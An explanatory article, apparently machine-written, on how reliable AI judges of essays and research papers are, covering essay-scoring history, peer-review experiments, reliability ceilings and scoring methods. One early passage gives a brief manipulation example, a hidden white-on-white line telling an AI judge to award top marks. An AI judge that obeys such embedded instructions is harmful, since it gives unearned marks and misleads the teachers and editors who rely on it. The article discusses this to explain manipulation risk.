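# Using AI systems to judge the quality of human-written work: how reliable the judgments are and how they can be manipulated

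## What AI judges of human writing are and where they are used

An AI judge of writing is a computer system that scores a text, ranks several texts by quality, or picks the better of two. Teachers use AI judges on student essays, testing companies use them on exam answers, and some scientific conferences use them on research papers. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time an AI judge was a program built specifically to mark essays. Since 2023 it can also be a general language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, which anyone can ask for a mark.

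### Two ways for a computer to mark an essay

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage will continue. It answers a request by producing a continuation, one fragment at a time. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, describes training text that ranges from the Odyssey to a local ice cream shop's blog, and a later stage in which people compare several of the model's replies and pick the ones they prefer. The developer then adjusts the model to produce replies more like those. So a general model already has tendencies before anyone gives it an essay to mark, and few of them come from marking essays.

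The prompt is the text that a user gives the model. For marking, it usually contains the essay, the question the writer was answering, and some instructions. These often include a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that in many cases also describes what earns each mark. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, used close to the simplest possible prompt. They gave several models the same instructions, stories and questions that they gave to three English teachers. One question, for instance, was how enjoyable a story was on a scale from 1 to 5. The models replied in ordinary sentences, and a simple rule extracted the number from each reply. The models were given no marked stories as examples.

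Older scoring programs have to be trained on essays that people have already marked. Rudner, Garcia and Welch (2005), in *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System*, describe the procedure these programs share. Human raters score a few hundred essays on one question. The program measures features of each essay, and a statistical procedure looks for the combination that best reproduces the raters' marks. The developer then tests the resulting formula on a new set of marked essays. IntelliMetric, a commercial program, measured more than 500 features, and in this evaluation it was trained on about 270 essays per question. Each new question required a new set of marked essays and a new formula.

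A scoring program's mark predicts what a particular group of raters would have given the essay, but a language model's mark has no such reference point unless someone supplies one. The model's mark depends on the wording of the prompt and on what the model learned to associate with good writing, so two teachers who word their instructions differently may get different marks for the same essay. Even with the same prompt, a language model may give an essay a 4 one time and a 3 the next, because it usually picks its words with some randomness, whereas a fixed formula always gives the same essay the same mark.

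### Reliability, validity, bias and manipulation

Suppose a teacher marks thirty essays on whether school should start later in the morning, giving each a score from 1 to 6. An AI judge then marks the same essays.

Reliability is how closely repeated judgments of the same text agree. An AI's marks are reliable if it marks the same essays again the next day and gives nearly all of them the same mark. Teachers can also be unreliable, either by changing their own minds or by disagreeing with a colleague who marks the same essays.

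Validity is how far a score measures the quality the marker wants to measure. If a teacher wants marks for the strength of the argument, but the AI's marks follow the length of the essay, those marks measure length, even if they are perfectly repeatable. They may still resemble the teacher's marks, because pupils with more to argue tend to write more.

Raters can agree closely even when their marks don't serve a test's purpose well. The GMAT, an entrance test for business schools, included two short essays for years. Rudner and colleagues found that two human raters' marks for the same GMAT essay had an average correlation of 0.83, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no such relation. The essays were added partly to predict who would do well in graduate study, but the marks were weak predictors. Across 277 studies from 1997 to 2004, the essay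 score's average correlation with later performance was 0.184, compared with 0.323 for the verbal score and 0.331 for the quantitative score. Business school requires much besides writing, so the low correlation does not prove that the raters misjudged the essays, but it does mean that their close agreement was no guide to how useful the marks would be for admissions.

A judge is biased if its marks are consistently too high or too low for reasons unrelated to the quality being judged. An AI that adds half a mark to any essay with headings is biased, and so is one that marks everybody too high. Verma and colleagues asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, using the conference's reviewer guidelines. Four of the models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini) accepted nearly all of the papers, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. The conference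 had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. The 137 papers may not have been representative of those submissions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A generous judge can still rank papers sensibly if its scores differ enough, but accept-or-reject verdicts that are almost always "accept" don't help an editor choose between papers.

A writer manipulates an AI judge by deliberately exploiting a bias or other weakness in it. For example, one pupil learns that longer essays get higher marks and pads theirs. Another adds a line in white type on a white page, telling the AI to award a 6. Neither change improves the essay. Bias can distort marks without any pupil knowing about it, but manipulation requires someone who knows or guesses how the marking works.

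### From Project Essay Grade to language models

Ellis Page taught English in an American high school in the early 1950s. He told Viadero (1995), in *Making the Grade*, that he had a box of papers to grade on weekends and the mathematics teachers did not. He began Project Essay Grade in December 1964, when he was at the University of Connecticut.

The computers of the day could not detect well-chosen words, but they could count how many words in an essay were missing from a list of common ones. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page called the quality itself a "trin", for intrinsic, and the countable stand-in a "prox", for approximation. His first trial used 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12, each marked by at least four teachers. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the program counted thirty features. The best single predictor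 of the teachers' marks was variation in word length, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation was 0.51 for average word length, 0.34 for the number of commas and 0.32 for essay length, while the number of paragraphs hardly mattered. All thirty features together had a correlation of 0.71 with the marks.

Page then derived a formula from half of the essays and applied it to the other half. Under the heading "Which One is the Computer?", he printed the correlations between five judges (four teachers and the computer), identified only by letters. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and the computer did not stand out. This was a striking result for 1967, but it was partly because the teachers agreed with each other only moderately. To blend in, the computer only had to agree with each teacher as well as the teachers agreed with one another.

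Critics had expected a computer to fail on originality. Page had 256 essays rated for five traits, each essay by eight teachers, and his thirty features predicted the marks for creativity (0.71) about as well as those for mechanics (0.69). The program was counting features that tend to accompany high marks for creativity, not measuring creativity itself, and the pupils presumably didn't know that anyone would count them. Page wrote that his programs largely ignored the order of words and sentences, so shuffling the sentences of a good essay would hardly have changed its mark.

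Commercial use came much later, in 1999, when the GMAT became the first large-scale test to use automated essay scoring, with a program called e-rater from the testing company ETS. In the process Rudner and colleagues describe, two human raters marked the early essays on each question, and a third settled any difference of more than one point. Once there were enough marked essays to train the program, it replaced one of the two raters, and the test's owners treated its mark as a check on the remaining human rater.

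In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, sponsored a public competition called the Automated Student Assessment Prize. Entrants tried to predict the human marks on thousands of pieces of student writing, and nine vendors of scoring programs took part in a separate trial on some of the same material. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner concluded from the trial that the programs were as accurate as human readers, and the claim was widely publicised. Les Perelman's *Critique of Mark D. Shermis & Ben Hamner* disputed it. Half of the samples were one-paragraph answers rather than essays, and the study did not define good writing, so it was unclear what the programs were supposed to judge accurately. The critique also made a statistical objection that in four of the eight sets of writing, the official human mark was the higher of the two when raters disagreed, which favoured any program that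 rounded up.

Programs of this generation did well on the questions they had trained on but often poorly on other kinds of writing (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*). Language models appeared to remove that limit, since one model would mark anything a user put in a prompt. ChatGPT opened to the public in late 2022. In May 2023 Chiang and Lee proposed using language models in place of human evaluators, and in June Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). In their tests, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. People still cite that figure in support of AI judges in general, but it covers only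 choices between chatbot answers, so using AI to judge student essays or research papers needs separate evidence.

Li and colleagues searched for studies that compared language models' essay marks with human marks, and found three from 2023, 31 from 2024 and another 31 from the first eight months of 2025. Agreement ranged from no better than chance to nearly complete.

### Present uses

Geography teachers in Singapore can use Markly, an education ministry tool that drafts feedback on written work, and some schools are trying it in English, history and social studies. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes an English teacher who first marks three to five scripts in detail so that the tool can copy his style. Teachers must review the feedback before students see it. Markly can also give grades, but the English teacher leaves that function off and grades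 the final work himself.

AI has a larger role in examinations. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements*, an AI engine trained on human ratings scores the speaking and writing answers in the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper from England's qualifications regulator, Ofqual, stresses validity, fairness, transparency and accountability.

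Conferences and journals use AI reviewers, which are AI judges that read a research paper and return a written review, a rating or both. According to Verma, more than half of the researchers in a recent survey said they had used AI tools while reviewing. For its 2026 meeting, the large AI conference AAAI added one AI review to the human reviews of each eligible paper.

Developers also use AI judges to evaluate and train other AI systems (*FairJudge*, 2026). The judge may be a reward model, which gives each text a single score for quality, or a language model that picks the better of two texts, a method called pairwise comparison. If the training material includes essays or stories, any bias in the judge can carry over into the new model's writing.

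### Repeating a mark, matching people and facing writers who know

Someone who says that an AI judge "works" may mean that it gives the same text the same mark twice, that its marks match people's marks, or that they still match once writers know about the AI. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

Chiang and Lee's experiment measured both how consistently a model repeated its own ratings and how closely it agreed with teachers. They had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, rate each of 200 human-written stories three times. Its three ratings for enjoyment were identical for 68.5 percent of the stories, while the three teachers gave identical ratings to only 9.5 percent. But the model and the teachers ranked the stories in only loosely similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.19 on a scale from -1 to 1, where 1 means identical order.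 The model's consistency is also less impressive than it looks, because its ratings clustered tightly around 4, which made identical ratings likely. The teachers agreed so little about enjoyment that there was little consensus for any model to match.

When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 a few examples of good judgments, it more often chose the same answer after they swapped the order of the two answers (77.5 percent of the time, up from 65). They still left the examples out of their standard prompt, partly because of the cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

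A stricter test than repetition is whether a judge gives the same mark after changes that don't affect the content. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) added blank lines and stray spaces to school essays, or reworded them without changing the meaning, and had four models mark the results from 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected mark to only 40 percent of the reworded essays. Each test used ten essays, and the models have since had successors, so the results are a good reason to run the check on any new judge but a weak guide to how it will do.

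Writers who know an AI will judge their work are the hardest case to test, because most collections of marked essays come from people who were writing for a human reader. In an early attempt, Rudner and colleagues hid 78 fabricated essays among 3,000 genuine GMAT essays and sent them all to IntelliMetric's makers for scoring. The program flagged every fake that copied out the question or repeated its own paragraphs, but it had trouble with essays that answered a different question, which it had not been set up to detect. On the genuine essays, its marks had an average correlation of 0.833 with the human marks, as close as the two human raters were to each other, but that figure did not reflect the trouble with the fakes. The test's owners did not think the weakness was serious, because a person would also read every essay.

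## What quality means and which human judgments set the standard

An AI judge can give the same work the same mark every time and still be wrong, so testing it requires a standard that the judge did not produce. Researchers usually use a human judgment, such as one expert's mark, the average of several marks, readers' preferences or a committee's decision. Sometimes they use a later outcome, such as how often other researchers cite a paper. Each standard captures part of what people mean by quality, and a judge can match one but not another.

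### Experts and readers

One expert's mark reflects knowledge of the subject, but also the expert's severity, taste and attention on the day. Averaging the marks of several experts removes much of this personal part. The amount removed depends on the reliability of the marks, which is the share of their variation, from 0 to 1, that comes from lasting differences between the texts rather than from error. A study of spoken-language tests, *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), estimated a reliability of 0.37 for one rater's fluency marks and 0.98 for the average of 80 raters.

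A standard formula connects those two figures. If one rater has reliability r, the average of n similar raters has reliability

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between individual raters (r) is 0.37, the average mark has a reliability of 0.54 with two raters, 0.85 with ten and 0.98 with eighty. Public collections of marked essays commonly have two raters per essay, so the human mark used to test an AI judge can contain a good deal of error.

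Readers' preferences show what people like or would go on reading, which matters a lot for a story. It matters less for a mathematical paper, because a reader without the training may prefer the clearer of two papers and not notice that its main result is false. Preferences also depend on which readers a researcher asks. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines human ratings relative to a particular population, such as everyone in a region who uses a product, or only licensed radiologists.

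### Two committees for the same paper

A committee adds discussion and a final decision to the individual marks. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice tested whether a second committee would decide the same way.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisit the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers randomly into two committees, and had each review the chosen papers independently. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26 percent. Each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

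The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They made copies of 882 submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and its own area chair, the person who recommends a decision. The committees did not know about the copies. They disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0 percent, whereas committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1 percent. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with only 99 in common, so a new committee would have changed about half of the accepted papers. The committees agreed least on which papers to choose for talks or special mention. One chose 29 and the other 25, with three in common.

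The 23 percent figure slightly understates the disagreement, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6 percent. Some authors put more effort into answering the friendlier set of reviews, which may have made the two decisions differ more often.

These numbers make a committee's decision an awkward standard for an AI reviewer. The two committees agreed on 77 percent of the papers, but both rejected most submissions, so a program that rejected everything would also have matched either committee on about 77 percent. High agreement with past decisions therefore means little unless the AI reviewer also identifies many of the accepted papers. Even then, half of those papers were accepted partly because of which committee reviewed them.

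Cortes and Lawrence also estimated that, after adjusting for harsh or lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from the paper and half from opinions that one reviewer did not share with the others. By the formula above, the average scores of three such reviewers should correlate at about 0.75 across committees if the reviewers' opinions are independent, but the observed correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers' scores converge when they discuss a paper, which makes the reviewers look more reliable than they are.

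*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates the same kind of disagreement from public reviews at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and runs into a similar problem. It puts disagreement between two simulated committees at 20 to 25 percent for 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. But when Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it predicted 21.9 percent disagreement, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6 percent. Huang says one reason consistency is overstated is that reviewers converge during discussion.

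### Citations and other later outcomes

One advantage of judging quality by a later outcome, such as citations, is that no reviewer decides it. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at recognising the best ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

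The near-zero figure probably understates how well reviewers judge papers. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two measures hardly varies, as *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) points out. The conference also didn't ask reviewers to predict citations in the main score. It asked about likely impact in a separate question, and those answers predicted citations slightly better (0.16). The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25), perhaps because clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations.

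Citations miss a paper's use in industry or public policy, and acceptance at a well-known conference can itself bring a paper readers. Citations also come years too late for anyone who has to decide now. Some people use the journal's average citation count instead, but *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* (McGargill, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 15 percent of articles receive half of the citations. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one article.

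### Why quality is hard to write down

Replacing flawed standards with a rubric for the AI judge to apply is difficult, because whoever writes the rubric must decide how much each criterion counts. Under the 2014 NeurIPS instructions, reviewers were to comment on technical quality, clarity, originality and significance, and then give one score from 1 to 10. The instructions gave no weights for these criteria. Two reviewers could therefore agree that a paper was sound, clear and unoriginal and still give it different scores. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this explains some of the disagreement between reviewers.

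The criteria can also conflict. The same instructions mention papers that are technically strong but unlikely to lead to further work, and papers that have a flaw but could open a new line of research. Someone still has to judge which kind is better, because listing the criteria doesn't determine how to weigh them.

The scale's labels also gave reviewers little help in choosing a score, since a 9 was an "excellent" paper, an 8 "very good" and a 7 "good". The instructions tried to define the top marks by adding that a 9 meant the top 15 percent of accepted papers and an 8 the top half. But most reviewers saw four papers, and nobody yet knew which papers the conference would accept. The instructions also asked for "absolute judgments", which is hard to square with a scale based on rank. A language model prompted with such a rubric gets the same vague words. Marked examples can help, although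 they depend on the judgment of whoever marked them.

Good work can also break the rules of its genre. A rubric that rewards a clear thesis in the first paragraph will mark down an essay that holds back its claim until the reader has seen the evidence, even when the delay makes the essay persuasive. A teacher can overrule the rubric for that essay, but writing the exception into the rubric is much harder because the rubric's author did not expect that approach. NeurIPS had a separate yes-or-no question for unusual papers that might have a major impact. The two committees' answers correlated at only 0.27, about half the figure for the main score. Part of the difference arises because a yes-or-no answer carries less information than a ten-point score, but asking directly about unusual work still didn't produce much agreement about it.

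Researchers can estimate some of the unstated weights from the scores reviewers give. ICLR reviewers mark soundness, presentation and contribution separately and also give an overall rating. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) analysed 150,634 ICLR reviews from 2024 to 2026, comparing reviewers of the same paper so that differences between papers could not affect the result. With the other marks held equal, one more point for presentation was associated with an overall rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher, and one more point for contribution with a rating about 0.5 standard deviations higher. Presentation had 37 to 41 percent of the weight of contribution in the overall ratings, and 33 to 39 percent in the final decisions.

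Polishing a paper would not necessarily raise its rating by that amount. The same person gives all the marks, so a reviewer who likes a paper overall may raise every one of them, and clear writing can help a reviewer see what the paper contributes. But Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which economists gave working papers higher ratings after language editing, so presentation probably has some effect of its own. An AI judge trained to reproduce overall ratings would learn to give presentation a similar weight, whether or not anyone thinks that weight is right.

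### One overall mark or separate marks

Scoring each trait separately makes explicit how much weight each one gets in the overall judgment. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers score clarity, rigour, significance and originality, and that the programme committee agree on how to combine the scores. A writer also learns more from a 5 for evidence and a 2 for organisation than from a 3 for the whole essay. But awarding a prize or filling a conference programme requires an overall ranking, so the judges still have to decide how to weight the traits.

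It is less clear that people can mark traits separately. McGargill and colleagues had reviewers assess 18 manuscripts in immunology and cancer biology, using one form for rigour, called Quality, and another for significance, called Impact. The two scores correlated at 0.73. Some overlap is natural because weak work is rarely important, but several manuscripts scored high on Quality and low on Impact. Reviewers disagreed more about Impact. This may be because rigour is the more objective trait, as is commonly thought, or because the Quality score combined 13 rating questions and the Impact score only five, and a score built from more questions tends to be steadier.

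The much larger ICLR data do not show the same pattern. Bichler and Gopal measured how closely reviewers of the same paper agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was poor on both soundness (about 0.16) and contribution (about 0.19). Trait marks are useful for feedback and for making explicit how much each trait counts. Testing an AI judge against them requires several reviewers per text, because one reviewer's mark for one trait is mostly noise.

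### The ceiling that human error sets

When human marks contain error, even an excellent AI judge cannot match them perfectly. Test theory gives the limit in a few steps.

Treat each human mark H as a stable part plus an error, and each AI mark A in the same way. The stable part is what would remain after averaging many repeated judgments. The reliability of the human marks is then the variance of their stable part divided by their total variance, and likewise for the AI. Assume that the errors are random, so that they are unrelated to the stable parts and to each other. Errors of this kind add to the spread of the marks but do nothing to make H and A rise and fall together. The observed correlation is therefore

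correlation(A, H) = correlation of the stable parts × √(reliability of A × reliability of H)

The correlation between the stable parts cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the human marks have a reliability of 0.6 and the AI's marks 0.95, the ceiling is the square root of 0.57, or about 0.75. A reliability of 0.6 is realistic for human marks. The correlation between two equivalent panels estimates the reliability of one panel, and in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees' average scores for the same papers had a correlation of 0.59.

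In this example, an AI reviewer with an observed correlation of 0.75 would have matched everything stable in the human scores. If the observed correlation were 0.60, the correlation between the stable parts of the AI and human scores would be about 0.8 (0.60 divided by 0.75). Making the AI perfectly repeatable would raise the highest possible observed correlation only from 0.75 to 0.77. Averaging two human panels instead of using one would raise it to about 0.84, so the money is better spent on more human marks.

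Many studies wrongly treat the agreement between two human raters as the ceiling for an AI judge. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) explains why this ceiling is too low. Two raters who each have a reliability of 0.6 will correlate at about 0.6, because both sets of marks contain error. A perfect judge would make no errors, so it would correlate with either rater at about 0.77, the square root of 0.6. An AI judge can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other and still be well short of perfect. If the AI is to replace one rater, a fairer target is how closely another human rater would agree with the averaged mark.

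Uto calculated both limits for two public essay collections, using quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement measure that behaves much like correlation when both sets of marks have the same average and spread. For trait marks on essays by English learners, the ceiling averaged 0.82 and the target for replacing one rater averaged 0.58. A scoring program trained on such essays had reached 0.69. For essays from the 2012 Hewlett competition, the ceiling was 0.93 and the target was 0.81, while a trained program reached 0.82. The programs' results come from slightly different set-ups, so the comparison is approximate. Still, such programs seem to predict the averaged mark about as well as another rater would, though their results are below the ceiling.

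The calculated ceiling assumes that raters' errors are random. If the raters and the AI all overvalue long essays, averaging the raters' scores does not remove that shared preference, which then looks like part of the stable score. Uto notes that a judge with perfect knowledge of the true quality would in that case fall short of the ceiling. A judge that shared the raters' preference would do better on the test than one that did not, so a correlation near the ceiling does not rule out a bias that people also have.

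### Error or real difference

The ceiling calculation treats all disagreement between raters as error, as if each text had one correct mark that averaging could estimate. But two careful readers may disagree because they want different things from an essay, in which case neither has made a mistake.

Guerdan and colleagues separate real differences in interpretation from lapses of attention, and add that the rating form itself can cause disagreement. A rater who thinks both "yes" and "no" are reasonable has to pick one, and another rater with the same view may pick the other. The same could happen to two teachers who both think an essay lies between a 4 and a 5. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. They tested how much this matters using five commercial language models that judged whether online comments were toxic. The usual method, which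 checks each model against one agreed label per comment, selected a model that performed 34 percent worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers. The size of the loss may not carry over to judgments of writing quality, since the test covered only toxicity.

Disagreement also makes it easy to overrate an AI judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined marks that six people gave to 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. On a scale from 0 to 4, the highest and lowest marks were at least two points apart for nearly half of the messages. GPT-4 had appeared to outperform the human raters at judging how well these contested messages explained the reason for a change. But the usual comparison measures the AI against the median of all six raters, which evens out individual differences,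 and measures each rater against the others' individual marks. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the others, GPT-4's advantage shrank.

In a collection of code summaries, He and colleagues found another distortion. Researchers call a summary contested because certain raters disagreed about it, so those raters will look inconsistent on it, while a rater whose marks weren't used to select it looks good by comparison. When the team put a human rater in the AI's place, that person gained the same apparent advantage. Across all the texts in their three collections, the best AI judges from the original studies did worse than a single human rater on the matched comparison. As of November 2026, three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement.

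A direct way to tell error from real disagreement would be to show people the other side's reasons and ask them to judge again. They should change their careless marks but keep the considered ones. The NeurIPS organisers came close to this in 2021, when they showed chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48 percent of the answers, the chair called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45 percent the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7 percent the chair thought the other committee was right. The answers covered only 99 of the 203 papers, and people don't like to admit mistakes, so some of the chairs who stood by their decisions were probably just being stubborn. Some disagreements also came from plain error, where one committee had missed an incorrect proof that the other had found.

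Both readings are therefore partly right, and they call for different treatment. Whether a proof is correct does not depend on taste, so more reviewers, or one better reviewer, will get closer to the answer. But if five readers give a story a 6 and five give it a 2, the average is a 4, which none of them gave. An AI judge that predicts the 4 matches the standard but misses the most useful fact about the story, that readers disagreed about it. Reporting the spread of marks, or separate scores for different groups of readers, would show this disagreement.

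Cortes and Lawrence give another reason to keep some subjectivity. Some decisions will be wrong whatever the process, but if reviewers vary, an unfashionable paper will sometimes get one who likes it. If many conferences or schools used the same AI judge, a writer whose work it undervalued would get the same low mark at all of them.

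## How an AI judge turns a text into a score

There are four common ways to get a score from an AI judge, and the scores they produce mean different things. A user can ask a language model to mark a text, or ask it to choose between pairs of texts and then combine its choices into scores. A developer can train a scoring model on texts that people have marked, or on pairs of texts for which people have chosen the one they prefer.

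### Asking for a mark

The prompt for an AI judge usually contains the essay, the question and a rubric. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) also told the model to act as a rater for a high-stakes English exam and specified a format for its reply. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for each fragment of text that could come next. When it reaches the score, nearly all of the probability usually falls on a few digits. The software then picks the most likely digit or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

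A single digit leaves out much of this information. Suppose a model marks two essays from 1 to 6. For the first essay it gives a 3 a probability of 0.1, a 4 a probability of 0.6 and a 5 a probability of 0.3. For the second essay the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The likeliest mark is a 4 in both cases, but an average weighted by the probabilities separates them:

expected mark = sum of (mark × its probability)

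If one essay gets 4.2 and another gets 3.8, rounding both scores to 4 hides the difference between them. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason a judge's scores can contradict its own direct comparisons.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared taking the AI judge's likeliest mark with taking a weighted average of the possible marks, using pairs of chatbot answers. The weighted average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o marked from 1 to 9, the likeliest marks tied for 17 percent of the pairs in one collection, and the average picked the better answer in 72 percent of those ties. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on summaries, translations and other tasks, and also found that weighted marks usually did better. Neither study covered student essays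 or research papers, but whole-number marks are just as coarse there, so the benefit probably carries over.

The method requires access to the probabilities, which some providers limit. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) mentions a commercial service that returns only the 20 likeliest fragments. That is enough for a scale from 1 to 6 but may not be for one from 0 to 100. A user without access can ask for the mark many times and average the replies, as Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) did in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, with 20 replies per text. Averaging also distorts scores at the ends of the scale. An essay can average 6 out of 6 only if the model puts all the probability on 6, so any doubt lowers the scores of the best essays and, similarly, raises those of the worst.

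The choice of scale matters too, though no scale is best everywhere. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models rate 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average human and average AI ratings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. However, 0–10 did best for chatbot answers, and the study had only 25 items of each kind. The task made more difference than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 when the raters judged how similar two sentences were and 0.582 when they judged summaries. Liu and colleagues tried five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each was best for at least one combination of model and task. A school would have to try several scales on essays that its own teachers had marked.

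In two studies, adding detail to a rubric did little to bring AI judges' scores closer to human ones. Yoshida had four models mark 12,100 essays by learners of English, using the exam's official 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it, or no rubric. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B agreed more closely with the experts when they had a rubric, but the full rubric was barely better than the summary. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse as the rubric got longer, because its marks became too generous. Murugadoss and colleagues found a similar result with GPT-4 Turbo on several kinds of text. The correlation between the model's scores and human ratings was 0.468 when the prompt only named the criterion, and 0.469 when it also defined the criterion and described every score. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of a long rubric.

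A model can also rewrite the rubric for its own use. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) had models mark ten essays at a time, compare their marks and reasons with the human marks, and propose a new rubric. The software kept the new rubric only if it improved agreement with human marks on 100 other essays. On one question from the 2012 Hewlett competition, agreement measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.26 with the official rubric and 0.48 with a rubric developed from a single line. Rewriting helped four of the five models on that question, but only two of the five on essays by English learners.

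The rewritten rubrics contained rules of the form "if X is observed, assign score s". Such rules can match what the raters rewarded without describing good writing any better. The procedure also uses 200 marked essays, so it is less convenient than just writing a prompt.

Prompted marks often fall in the wrong part of the scale. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate 232 submissions to the ICLR conference from 1 to 10, using only titles and abstracts. They chose papers whose reviewer scores covered the whole range, but 97 percent of the model's ratings fell between 6 and 8, and 87 papers shared the highest rating. The ratings still had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the reviewers' scores. But if a 6 had been enough for acceptance, the model would have rejected only 4.3 percent of the papers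 that reviewers scored below 6. This bunching, called score compression, gives the best work too low a mark, the weakest work too high a mark, or both.

### Combining choices between pairs

For a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two texts and the model picks the better one. Researchers often ask twice with the order swapped, because some models favour the first text and others the second. A single choice gives little information, so the judge compares many pairs, and a statistical model turns the results into a score for each text.

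The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of one text beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the scores of texts A and B. If the scores are equal, each text has a 0.5 chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 0.73, and a lead of 2 raises it to 0.88. The software finds the scores that make the judge's actual choices most probable.

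Suppose an AI judge compares essays A and B 15 times and picks A 10 times. It also picks B over C in 10 of 15 comparisons. A's odds of beating B are 2 to 1, so the formula makes A's score 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than B's. B's score is higher than C's by the same amount. Only the differences between scores matter, so C's score can be set to 0, which makes B's 0.69 and A's 1.39. The judge has never compared A with C, but these scores imply that A would win 80 percent of the time, or 12 times in 15.

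If the judge also compares A with C, and A wins only 9 times in 15, no set of scores fits all three results exactly. The best-fitting scores make each essay's expected number of wins equal its actual number, which is 19 for A, 15 for B and 11 for C. Those scores are 0.73, 0.37 and 0. The order is the same, but A's weak result against C narrows both the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C.

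The model also assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If the judge had picked A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 10 to 5, every essay would have 15 wins and the same score, just as if the judge had tossed a coin. Huang and Zhou cite evidence that AI judges have such circular preferences. If an essay wins every comparison, a higher score always fits its record better, so the software has to impose some limit.

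*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) notes that the scores are fixed only up to a constant. Adding 5 to all of them does not change the probability that one essay beats another. A score therefore shows only how an essay compares with others in its group, and the best of thirty poor essays still gets the highest score. To turn the scores into grades, someone has to add essays whose grades are already known.

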